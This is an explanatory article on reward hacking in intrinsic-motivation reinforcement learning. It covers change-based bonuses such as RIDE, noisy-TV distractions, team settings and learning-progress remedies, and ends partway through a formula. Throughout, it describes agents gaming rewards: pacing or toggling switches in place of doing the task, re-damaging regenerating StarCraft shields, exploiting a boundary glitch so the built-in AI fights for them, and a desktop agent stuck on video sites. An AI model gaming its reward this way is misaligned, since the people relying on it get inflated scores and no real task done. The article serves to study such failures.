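# Reward hacking in intrinsic-motivation reinforcement learning: agents that exploit easily influenced state features

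## What intrinsic reward is and how it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward normally comes from the task itself, such as a point for winning a game or for putting a dirty mug in the sink. In many tasks, that reward is so rare that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Designers then often add an intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself and which is given for exploring, being surprised or affecting the surroundings. This can make the task learnable, but the agent may pursue the intrinsic reward instead and leave the task undone. If the intrinsic reward is given for changing things, the agent can collect it by changing whatever changes most easily, often its own position.

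### States, actions and two rewards

At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every state, a probability for each available action. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

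The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Learning means adjusting the policy to maximize the expected return. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a match or an attempt at a maze.

A state can be an image or a list of numbers. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) represents it as a vector of D components. Each component is a state feature, such as a player's horizontal position, an enemy's remaining health, or whether a door is open.

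Extrinsic reward is what the environment gives for the task, and it is sparse when it arrives rarely, often only on a win or a loss. *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. On one map, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal tile in the next room, and it receives no reward until it gets there. Rewards are even sparser in longer games. In Pokémon Red, an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before its first large reward, such as the badge for beating a gym leader, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, so a method that learns by comparing returns can't tell which attempts were better.

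The usual remedy is to add the two rewards together:

r = r_ext + α · r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and α is what Park and colleagues call the intrinsic reward scale. Other papers use different weights. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) puts a separate weight on each reward, while *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) weights the intrinsic reward by λ and the extrinsic reward by 1 − λ. These forms are equivalent as long as the extrinsic weight is above zero, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. Yu's λ corresponds to α = λ/(1 − λ).

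α sets the weight of the bonus relative to the task reward, so its effect depends on the size of the task reward. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, a win earns a reward of 1 in the combat game StarCraft II and 100 in simulated football, so the same α gives the bonus a hundred times more relative weight in StarCraft. No general rule sets α. Most methods use a constant tuned by hand, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and the tuned values can differ widely. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned the scale separately for every map. For one curiosity method, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next state, they chose 0.1 on the small key-and-door map and 0.000001 on a map with two coloured doors, a 100,000-fold difference between two small grid worlds with the same learning algorithm.

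### Paying for change

A change-based reward grows with how much the state features change from one step to the next. In its general form it is a weighted sum:

r_int = Σ w_d · |s_d(t+1) − s_d(t)|, summed over the features d

where s_d(t) is the value of feature d at time t and the feature weight w_d sets how much a change in that feature counts. Units act as hidden weights here. Record a position in centimetres where it used to be in metres, and its changes count a hundred times as much.

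Rewarding an agent for changing its surroundings is appealing because many tasks require such changes, such as opening a door, pushing a box or reducing an enemy's health. The reward also needs no description of the goal. In *RIDE*, Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) use the distance between learned descriptions of successive states as the bonus. They found that their agents received much more reward for interacting with objects they could control than for other behaviour. The bonus also did not fade, because states keep changing however well the agent knows them. A reward for prediction error shrinks towards zero as the agent's predictions improve, which can leave the agent with no incentive to explore before it has solved the task.

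That last advantage is double-edged, since a bonus that never fades never stops competing with the task.

Some designers reward an agent only for its influence, meaning the part of a change that its action caused. They estimate how much a feature changes after the agent's action and subtract how much it would have changed on average after other actions. Park and colleagues do this for every agent in a team, with random actions as the comparison. The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ticking of a clock, but the agent is still rewarded for easy changes, and its own position is about the easiest thing for it to influence.

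### When the bonus outbids the task

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, define reward hacking as "convergence to behaviors maximizing composite rewards to the detriment of real rewards". The composite reward is the sum r, and the real reward is r_ext. The definition concerns the behaviour an agent finally settles on, so it doesn't cover an agent that chases the bonus early in training and later turns to the task. That agent has explored, as the bonus was meant to make it do. Lidayan and colleagues note that the best policy for such a sum is in general not the best policy for the original task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, likewise warn that intrinsic rewards often unintentionally change which policies are optimal. This kind of hack can therefore occur without any fault in the learning algorithm, and a better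 algorithm would find it sooner.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. A room contains a pressure plate and a door, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If the agent stands still on the plate for 50 of those steps, the door opens and the task pays 10. The intrinsic reward has a weight of 1 on the agent's position and 0 on everything else, so that each step of movement earns α. Leave discounting aside. An agent that does the task stands for 50 steps and can walk about for the other 50:

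standing: 50α + 10

An agent that ignores the plate and paces up and down the whole time gets:

pacing: 100α

Pacing yields more reward than the plate when 100α exceeds 50α + 10, which means when α exceeds 0.2. At α = 0.1, the plate yields 15 and pacing yields 10. At α = 0.5, the plate yields 35 and pacing yields 50, so an agent that has learned perfectly never opens the door.

Keeping α below 0.2 is not quite safe either. At α = 0.1, the agent gives up 0.1 in movement bonus for each step on the plate, or 5 over the 50 steps, and the door gives no reward until the last step. An agent that has never opened the door has experienced only the lost bonus, so it may well settle on pacing even though staying on the plate would earn more in total. Under the strict definition of Lidayan and colleagues, this is a failure to explore rather than a hack, because pacing does not maximise the composite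 reward. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' looser description, in which the agent optimises for the shaped reward at the expense of the actual one, covers both hacks and this kind of failure. Both produce plenty of bonus and no task reward, so they look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires knowing the highest composite return that any policy could reach, which is easy in a room with one plate and seldom possible in a large game.

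Rewarding influence instead of raw change makes no difference in this room. Suppose a random action moves the agent half the time. Moving then scores 1 − ½ = ½, and standing still scores 0 − ½ = −½. The plate plan earns 25α − 25α + 10 = 10, and pacing earns 50α. The threshold is still 0.2 because the comparison with random actions lowers both totals by the same amount.

Setting the weight on the agent's own position to 0 and the weight on the door to 1 removes the conflict for every positive α, because pacing then earns nothing and standing on the plate earns 10 + α. Marino and colleagues used this fix in earlier work on locomotion, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel describe as rewarding changes only in features outside the agent's own body. Raileanu and Rocktäschel object that someone has to specify which features are outside the body, which is difficult in many settings.

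Even a correct division may not be enough. Suppose the room also has a light switch, away from the plate, and the agent can toggle the light at every step it spends there. The light isn't part of the agent's body, so it gets the same weight as the door. Ignoring the time spent walking, an agent that stays at the switch earns 100α. One that spends 50 steps on the plate and 50 at the switch earns 50α for the light, α for the door and 10 for the task. Staying at the switch earns more when 100α exceeds 51α + 10, which is when α is above about 0.204. Removing the agent's position from the reward moved the conflict to another feature and barely changed the threshold.

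The reward adds up the size of every change, including changes back to an earlier value. An agent can therefore keep collecting reward from the light, whereas the door opens only once. A well-known set of StarCraft combat tasks had a similar problem. It rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields, and the units of one race regenerate their shields. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agents learned to hold back when they could have destroyed such a unit, let its shields recover, and then damage it again. That reward was designed by hand to guide agents through the task and had nothing to do with curiosity, but the agents exploited it in the same way, by repeatedly changing a feature that returns to its earlier value. The feature was also outside the agents' own bodies, since the shields belonged to the enemy.

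Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent scores in ways that the rules allow but that miss their purpose, as in the shield trick. In the second, the environment is underspecified, and the agent finds a glitch or an omission that lets it bypass the challenge. This happened in the same StarCraft tasks. Agents trained on a plain reward for winning discovered that if they ran out of the area where the learning system controlled them, the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. The developers fixed this by changing the boundary rules. Dharna and colleagues note that the episode would belong in the first category if the developers had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, and they accept that the line between the two is fuzzy. Gaming an intrinsic reward usually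 falls in the first category, but the environment also contributes. Without the switch, the weights that exclude the agent's position would have been sound.

### Easy, unpredictable, irrelevant

A state feature can be easy for the agent to change, impossible to predict, or irrelevant to the task. These properties are independent and occur in every combination, though discussions of distracted agents tend to conflate them.

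| Feature | Easy to change | Predictable | Matters to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own position, in the room with the plate | yes | yes | yes |
| A light switch within reach | yes | yes | no |
| A die that the agent must roll in a board game | yes | no | yes |
| A television whose remote control picks a random channel | yes | no | no |
| The door that the plate opens | no | yes | yes |
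| A heavy crate in a corner | no | yes | no |
| A random signal that determines the right action | no | no | yes |
| A television that runs by itself | no | no | no |

The agent's position is relevant to the task, which requires the agent to be on the plate, but it is the entry most often misjudged. The hack is possible because the reward increases with the amount of change in the position, while the task requires the agent to reach a particular position and stay there. Removing irrelevant features would therefore not prevent this hack.

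Unpredictability is mainly a problem for rewards based on surprise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates uncertainty that more experience can reduce from noise that it cannot. A reward for prediction error cannot distinguish the two, so an agent can end up watching a television that shows random pictures. With a reward for changing the state, the effect depends on whether the agent controls the television. If the television runs by itself and its picture is part of the state, every action earns the same extra reward, which gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. If the agent observes only what is in front of it, however, it is rewarded for facing the screen. If the agent has the remote, it can produce large changes at will, and both kinds of reward encourage it to press the button.

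Dharna and colleagues describe a Pokémon agent that got stuck collecting reward from noise it did not control. Its developer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had stored before. This got the agent out of the starting room quickly, but it then stopped in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept combining into new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new fixed the problem.

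Remedies for noise can work well, but they address only noise. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, added a random distractor to three MiniGrid tasks and made its noise depend on the agent's actions. Most exploration methods dropped to almost no successes. The two that kept solving the tasks throughout training used an ensemble of separately trained predictors and rewarded the agent where the predictors disagreed. On pure noise, predictors with enough data all come to forecast the same average, so the disagreement and the reward fade. This would not help an agent with a change-based reward and a light switch, because the switch is already perfectly predictable.

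Relevance is the hardest of the three to detect. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) uses small synthetic environments that vary the properties one at a time. In these environments, a feature is controllable if the agent's action changes it and relevant if it determines the reward. For features the agent can't control, a separate setting determines the probability that the feature keeps its value until the next step. At 0.5 the feature is a coin flip, and at 1 it never changes. The feature is equally relevant at every setting, because the rewarded action is always the one that matches it. Pendharkar trained image encoders, which are networks that compress what the agent sees, and tested whether a simple classifier could recover the feature from the encoders' output.

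Encoders trained to predict the future, without access to reward, lost the coin-flip feature. In the main environment, the classifier recovered it 51 to 52 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. An encoder trained to infer the agent's action did no better on this feature. Any features it kept were controllable ones, relevant or not, and only one of three training runs showed even this pattern cleanly. An encoder that also learned from reward labels kept the relevant features and dropped the rest. With labels on only 2 percent of transitions, the classifier already reached 77 percent. These encoders chose no actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would game a bonus. It is relevant to choosing feature weights, because the encoders learned which features mattered from information about the task reward and not from control or predictability.

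The heavy crate shows the risk of correcting for easily influenced features by giving more weight to features that seldom change. Park and colleagues do this with a measure of how varied each feature's changes are. Such a rule favours the door over the agent's position, but it favours the crate just as much as the door.

### Teams of agents and QMIX

Several of the most detailed experiments on change-based rewards use teams of agents that share one reward and each see only part of the environment. In the StarCraft tasks in *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018), for example, each agent controls one soldier and the team has to defeat an enemy group. Training takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can use the full state of the game, but afterwards each agent must act on its own observations alone. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

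The bonus is harder to balance against the task reward in a team, because each extra agent adds another easily influenced position while the task reward stays the same. Suppose the door in the example opens only if five agents all stand still for 50 steps, and the team still receives 10 for opening it. Doing the task then earns 250α + 10 and pacing earns 500α, so pacing earns more once α exceeds 0.04, a fifth of the earlier threshold.

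QMIX is the learning algorithm underneath several of these experiments. Each agent has a network that takes in the agent's own history of observations and actions and estimates a value for every action open to it. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the whole team, Q_tot. The full state enters at this point, by setting the weights of the mixing network, and those weights are never negative. Raising one agent's value can therefore never lower the team's:

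∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a

So if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team picks the joint action with the highest Q_tot, and no agent needs to know what the others observe. During training, the algorithm moves Q_tot towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best joint action at the next step. Any intrinsic reward is added to the extrinsic reward before this update, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two.

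Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that because QMIX's weights must be non-negative, it can approximate but not exactly represent situations in which one agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Two agents who must push a heavy object together are in this situation, because pushing is worth the effort only if the other agent pushes too. Moving the object is hard for the agents to do and hard for the algorithm to value, whereas each agent can change its own position alone.

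## Grid worlds: reward for changing a learned representation

RIDE (Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration) is one of the simplest change-based rewards. Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed it for a single agent, mainly in MiniGrid mazes that are generated anew for each episode. The agent rarely sees the same state twice in these mazes, so a bonus for states that are new over all of training treats nearly every state as new and gives little guidance. RIDE's reward for change does not depend on this kind of novelty, but it requires a way to measure the size of a change.

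### Two models and a distance

Raw features measure change badly. In a grid world described in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021), the observation records each cell's contents as a number, such as 10 for the agent and 5 for a key. If an empty cell is 0, one step changes two cells by 10 each, a distance of about 14, while picking up the key changes one cell by 5. A reward for the size of the change therefore favours walking over picking up the key, only because the agent has the larger code. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel computed their bonus from raw observations, their agents solved none of the tasks.

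RIDE measures change in a learned representation φ(s), a list of numbers that a neural network called the encoder computes from the state. The way of training it comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, and uses two more networks:

- The inverse model takes φ(s_t) and φ(s_{t+1}) and predicts which action the agent took between them.
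- The forward model takes φ(s_t) and the action and predicts φ(s_{t+1}).

The errors of both the forward and inverse models train the encoder. With the forward model alone, the encoder could make the next point perfectly predictable by mapping every state to the same point, but every distance, and therefore the bonus, would then be zero. The inverse model discourages this collapse because two identical points carry no information about the action.

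Pathak and colleagues used the forward model's error as the intrinsic reward. RIDE keeps their encoder but pays for distance:

r_int = ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1})

The numerator is the straight-line distance between two successive representations. N(s_{t+1}) is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode, starting at 1.

### Back and forth between two states

The divisor is there because Raileanu and Rocktäschel expected agents to shuttle between two states with distant representations. Suppose the distance is D and the agent shuttles for 100 steps. Without the divisor it earns 100D. With it, each state receives 50 visits, and visit number k pays D/√k:

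2D · (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√50) ≈ 25D

The agent still gets some reward for the loop. Walking through 100 new states, each at distance d from the last, gives a total reward of 100d, so shuttling remains the better plan if D is more than about four times d.

Agents trained without the divisor did fall into the loop. In a maze of twelve rooms, they never visited more than about ten different states per episode, while agents with the full bonus visited about 100. After training, they went back and forth between two states. On easier mazes they could still learn the task, though more slowly. The learning algorithm also rewarded some randomness in the choice of actions, which sometimes broke the loop, and an agent that then found the goal could learn from it. On those mazes the loop looks more like a failure to explore than a hack in the strict sense of Lidayan and colleagues, because a better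 plan was available under the same reward. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), including Raileanu and Rocktäschel, found that RIDE and two similar methods failed on a MiniGrid task without their episodic counts.

The divisor would also help in the earlier room, where an agent can toggle a light instead of standing on the plate that opens the door. If the bonus depends only on the light and the door, staying at the switch for 100 steps earns about 25.5α. Spending half the time on the plate earns about 17.3α for the light, α for the door and 10 for the task. Staying at the switch therefore earns more only when α exceeds about 1.4, compared with 0.204 without the divisor.

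The count reduces the reward only when states repeat, so it doesn't stop an agent from exploiting an easily changed feature that has many values. If the switch were instead a button that steps a lamp through a hundred colours, each as different from the last as on is from off, every press would produce a state that is new in this episode. The divisor would stay at 1, and the threshold would drop back to 0.204. A row of ordinary switches has the same effect. Seven of them have 128 combinations, so an agent can flip one at a time for 100 steps without repeating a state.

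A bonus based only on counts can favour an easily influenced feature even when that feature takes few values. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display dark, or keeps the display active. The active display responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a random rule that the agent already knows. The observations take only four values, but over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence a later observation, also favours the display. The machine has no task reward, so the proof concerns what an agent learns, not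 whether it completes a task.

The divisor also fails if something else makes every state unique. In MiniGrid, RIDE counts full observations rather than representations, so a visible clock would keep N at 1 and the loop would again earn the full 100D. Henaff and colleagues demonstrated the problem with NovelD, another method that uses episodic counts. It failed completely on MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks whose observations include a step counter. Counting only the agent's position made NovelD work on a room-crossing task, and counting only the game's text messages made it work on a skill task called Freeze, but neither change worked on both tasks.

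Their replacement, E3B, fits an ellipse to the representations from the episode so far and gives a larger bonus to states further outside it. It beat the other methods across 16 MiniHack tasks without hand-picked features. Its effect on the hundred-colour lamp would depend on the encoder. The bonus shrinks as the agent cycles through the colours if they lie along one line in the representation, but each new colour earns the full bonus if every colour has its own direction.

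Resetting the counts every episode also has a drawback. Parisi and colleagues describe an agent that starts at A and can go either to B, which leads to C and back, or to D, a dead end. Circling between B and C yields more reward than staying in D, and each reset erases the record of earlier circling, so the agent never visits D. They reset the counts at random times instead. They say the problem matters mainly when the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone.

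### Why the reward does not train the encoder

Raileanu and Rocktäschel train the encoder φ only on the two prediction tasks, not on the intrinsic or extrinsic reward, and give the policy a separate network. If the reward did train the encoder, the bonus could rise with no change in behaviour. For example, multiplying every representation by ten would make every distance, and therefore every bonus, ten times larger. Training could also push apart the representations of two states that the agent can easily move between, which would increase the bonus for going back and forth between them.

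However, training the encoder without the reward does not fix the scale of its dimensions. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder with a forward and an inverse model on images of moving dots. The training allowed unequal scaling, and the encoder stretched some dimensions more than others. RIDE's bonus is a distance in φ, so such stretching would give features different weights in the bonus without anyone having chosen them.

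In the same experiments, a given action shifted the representation by about the same amount wherever the dot was. If RIDE's encoder behaved this way, the bonus would depend mainly on which action the agent took and hardly at all on what the action achieved.

### What the inverse model filters out

According to Raileanu and Rocktäschel, the encoder has no incentive to record what actions cannot influence, so distractions should earn the agent nothing. Ivashkov and colleagues' experiments with moving dots support the claim about the encoder. With one controlled dot and one moving at random, the representation varied in two dimensions, which matches the controlled dot alone. With two independently controlled dots, a controlled pair that moved together, and a random dot, it varied in six dimensions, which again matches the controlled dots alone.

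The same result shows the limit of the filter, because every controllable dimension stayed. Training the encoder to predict actions does not make it favor a door over a lamp. The agent's position is the easiest feature to influence, and it is among the most likely to remain because it gives the most direct evidence of a movement.

The inverse model may even favour such features over the ones that matter to the task. When an agent pushes a block, the agent's own motion identifies the action, so the block adds little information. Ivashkov and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could recover physical quantities from the representation in a block-pushing task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent's position scored 0.993 and the block's orientation 0.664. An encoder trained with a constraint on the distribution of its outputs, instead of an inverse model, scored 0.931 for orientation.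 With a more flexible readout, the orientation scores rose to 0.882 with the inverse model and 0.987 with the constraint, so much of the information was present in the inverse model's representation but harder to extract.

Pathak and colleagues wanted a representation that keeps what the agent controls and what affects the agent, such as a car with another driver, and drops everything else, such as leaves in a breeze. The inverse model does not reliably keep features that affect the agent but are outside its control. In Pendharkar's experiments it lost the reward-relevant coin-flip feature, though the feature could survive when the actions in the training data were correlated with it. What the encoder keeps therefore also depends on the agent's behaviour. If an agent tends to press a button whenever a light flashes, the light helps predict the action, so the encoder may keep it even though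 the agent has no control over it.

### Doors, steps and a ball that changes colour

To see what RIDE rewards, Raileanu and Rocktäschel recorded the mean intrinsic reward per action over 100 episodes in a seven-room maze. They compared RIDE's rewards with those from Pathak's curiosity bonus and from random network distillation, which rewards states where a network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network.

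| Action | RIDE | Curiosity | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 0.0490 | 0.0055 | 0.0032 |
| Moving forward | 0.0181 | 0.0056 | 0.0026 |
| Turning | 0.0071 | 0.0052 | 0.0031 |

RIDE's average reward for opening a door was 2.7 times its average reward for a step forward, while the two rival methods rewarded the actions almost equally. But an agent takes many more steps than it opens doors, and opening all six doors once yields a total reward of about 0.29, the same as just over sixteen steps forward. In a harder maze with hidden keys and blocked doors, the ratio was smaller, with average rewards of 0.0005 for opening a door and 0.0003 for actions that involved no object.

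RIDE solved the hardest maze tasks, on which the rival methods had found no reward after more than 100 million frames of training. The bonus suits the room mazes because the agent can change little in them except doors, and the doors lie on the way to the goal.

In two experiments, the bonus conflicted with the task. In one, chasing moving obstacles earned a large bonus, but a collision lost the agent 1 point and ended the episode. The agents learned to avoid the obstacles. Because a collision also ended the bonus, the incentive to neglect the task was weaker than it would be with a lamp the agent could press indefinitely.

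The other experiment added a ball to the seven-room maze. Whenever the agent took one particular action, the ball switched to a random colour. The curiosity agent was drawn to the ball and did worse, and the agent with a count-based bonus needed more training time. RIDE still performed well, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel present as robustness to noise.

The reason for that success is less clear. The agent triggers the colour change, as it would with a television and a remote control, so a new colour is evidence of the action and the encoder may well record it rather than ignore it. The divisor could also explain the success, because MiniGrid objects come in six colours and an agent that stands still and keeps triggering the ball soon runs out of new states. A test using a ball with hundreds of colours would distinguish between the two explanations.

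### Telling useful impact from useless impact

Raileanu and Rocktäschel end by calling for algorithms that can distinguish desirable from undesirable impact. They describe actions that change the environment a lot without helping with the task as distractions.

Much of the later work applies the idea in new settings. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Solve Tasks with Exploring Prior Behaviours*, use the distance bonus without the visit count for simulated navigation and a robot arm. They rescale the bonus by a running average of its size. They also steer the agent towards states from a demonstration, which supplies information about the task that the bonus lacks, since measuring influence does not by itself show which influence helps. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) applies an impact reward to robots that explore indoor scenes, and estimates visit counts with a density model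 because there are too many possible states to count. *CAIMAN* (2025) rewards robots for the causal influence of their actions on their surroundings. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) interprets RIDE as a model of effectance, a psychological term for the drive to have effects on the world.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the intrinsic bonus by a weight that depends on the current state, and trains the weight so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task reward that follows. In MiniGrid, this led to faster and steadier learning than a fixed weight, though it was tested with Pathak's curiosity bonus, not RIDE's. Before the agent's first success, there is no task reward to correlate the bonus with. The weight also depends on the state, not on what the agent changes, so when a lamp and a door are both within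 reach, the same weight multiplies the bonus for changing either one.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched automatically for a good intrinsic reward. The candidates rewarded four generic MiniGrid events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. The main search selected a reward that counted only the first pickup, drop and toggle of each episode, so the agent gained nothing by repeating them. On a task not used in the search, this reward beat both the task reward alone and a novelty bonus, but only 4 of 20 training runs solved the task. With a hand-designed reward for only key pickups and opening the initially locked door, all 20 runs solved it.

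The two rewards also differed in how often the agent could receive them within an episode, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of events. On another task, where the hand-designed reward also used generic events, the searched reward did better. This suggests that much of the hand-designed reward's earlier advantage came from specifying which pickups and doors mattered.

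## Shortcuts built in as tests: a television and a tampering action

A maze or game contains many things that could draw an agent away from its task, so the cause of a failure is hard to isolate. Some researchers have therefore added a source of intrinsic reward that is easy to obtain but does not help with the task, then compared agents trained with and without it. The colour-changing ball in RIDE's maze was a mild version of this test.

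### A television with a remote control

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward, in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The bonus is the one that Pathak and colleagues used, the forward model's error:

r_int = ‖f(s_t, a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where f is the forward model. The agents often scored well anyway. With a representation from an inverse model, they collected more game points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. One reason is that losing a life sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it can already predict, so staying alive earns more bonus.

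The games did not reveal the attraction to random noise that Burda and colleagues expected from theory. Once the predictor is perfect, only random transitions still produce reward, and the most random one produces the most.

Burda and colleagues tested agents in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for getting there. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an extra action that let the agent switch it to a random channel.

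Learning slowed drastically, but with long enough training some runs still learned to reach the goal consistently. In those runs the television delayed learning but did not cause a hack in the strict sense. The other runs are harder to classify, because that depends on whether changing channels earned more total reward than reaching the goal. Agents with an inverse model slowed down too. As with the colour-changing ball, the agent triggers the noise itself, so an inverse model can learn to encode it.

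### News pages and video sites

Computer desktops already contain equivalents of the television. In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) to operate a real desktop with mouse and keyboard. The agent had no task beyond exploring. The reward for each action combined how much the image and text on the screen changed, how much the screens after the action differed from those before it, how badly a separate model predicted the next screen, and how well the agent's stated intention matched the text on display. An action in an invalid format earned nothing.

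Niu and colleagues found that their agents "get stuck on irrelevant, perpetually novel stimuli", such as the first item on a news page or a video site. They mention this in one sentence and do not measure how often it happened. Their main score was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measures the average dissimilarity between the screens an agent visits. This is close to what the agent was rewarded for, and an agent stuck on a video site would score well. Training raised the score from 0.21 to 0.51. The prediction error also stayed high throughout. Niu and colleagues interpret this as sustained curiosity, but an endless supply of news and video would have the same effect.

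To counter the stagnation, they retrained the original model on a selection of its most varied trajectories. The score rose slightly, to 0.53, but for the same reason this does not show whether the agents left the video sites. There was also no task reward, so the case can't show how much reward the agents would have lost to the attraction.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

One remedy for televisions is to reward an agent for getting better at predicting, and not for predicting badly. The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, called Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks:

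- The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The system updates it at regular intervals.
- The error model estimates how large an error the dynamics model would have made on the same step before its latest update.

The bonus is the difference between the two errors on a logarithmic scale:

r_int = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

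Suppose an update cuts the squared error in predicting a light switch from 0.4 to 0.1. Flipping the switch then earns the agent a reward of ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 = ln 4, or about 1.39. An update doesn't reduce the error on a television showing random pictures, so watching it earns zero on average, though a single picture may earn slightly more or less.

A simpler design would keep a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on the same step. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that a reward based on one such model, without the averaging, can be negative even while the model is learning. With the averaging, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. Both results assume Gaussian noise that is independent from step to step. Random photographs don't meet this assumption, so the experiments matter more here than the proofs.

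The first experiment used images of handwritten digits and no agent. A zero was always followed by the same zero, and a one by a random digit from two to nine. The learning-progress reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it gave a higher reward for the random digits.

In a maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward, choosing the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph, like changing the channel on a television. Agents with the learning-progress reward visited 1,340 places on average, more than with any other method. Without this noise, a method based on the distance between states did slightly better than learning progress, with 1,276 places compared with about 1,269.

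Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, shows a clearer trade-off. An extra control froze the car and returned random observations. The figures are the share of positions and speeds that the agents covered:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Curiosity with an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% |
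| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but without noise the method did much worse than the two best. In the noisy version, its lead over disagreement is smaller than the spread among its own five runs.

When agents also received a task reward, learning progress did best in four of six Atari games. When idle actions replaced the screen with a photograph, learning progress's score in Space Invaders fell by 3.9 percent, while the score of the method that had done best in the unmodified game fell by 100 percent. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, learning progress began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

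### Would it stop an agent at the light switch?

None of these experiments included a distraction that was predictable and easy to control, so the answer has to come from the formula. In the earlier room, standing on a plate for 50 steps opens a door that gives a reward of 10, and a light switch is within reach. A change-based reward is given for every flip of the switch, indefinitely, whereas a learning-progress reward stops once the dynamics model has learned what the switch does. After that, staying at the switch gives no reward and opening the door still gives 10, for any positive α. The same is true of pacing up and down and of a lamp with a hundred colours, although the model takes longer to learn the lamp.

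Rewarding learning progress removes the lasting incentive, but it also gives up what made change-based rewards attractive, which is that they don't fade before the agent has solved the task. While the bonus lasts, it doesn't favour the door over anything else the agent can learn, and the agent will first practise whatever is easiest to influence.

The logarithm can also prolong the reward from a simple feature. Halving an error from 0.0004 to 0.0002 earns as much reward as halving it from 0.4 to 0.2, so the feature keeps producing reward until its error stops shrinking in proportion to its size. This happened quickly in the digit experiment.

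A bonus that has faded can return. In *What You Think is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language agent a bonus for the gap between its written prediction of the next view and the view itself. A small network translated between the two, and it learned so fast that the bonus shrank early, so they reset the network to random values whenever its error levelled off. Each reset restored the bonus for familiar states, and success on the tasks rose afterwards. The researchers controlled the resets, but an agent that could trigger them could earn the same bonus repeatedly.

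### A reward with a ceiling

A designer can instead cap in advance the total reward an agent can earn, however often it repeats an action. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a reward of this kind and gave the agent a button that resets it.

The reward is homeostatic, which means that it pays for bringing internal needs back towards a set level, as eating relieves hunger. The agent has three needs, for seeing new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the matching event happens. The total drive D is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The bonus at each step is the fall in D:

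r_int = D(t) − D(t+1)

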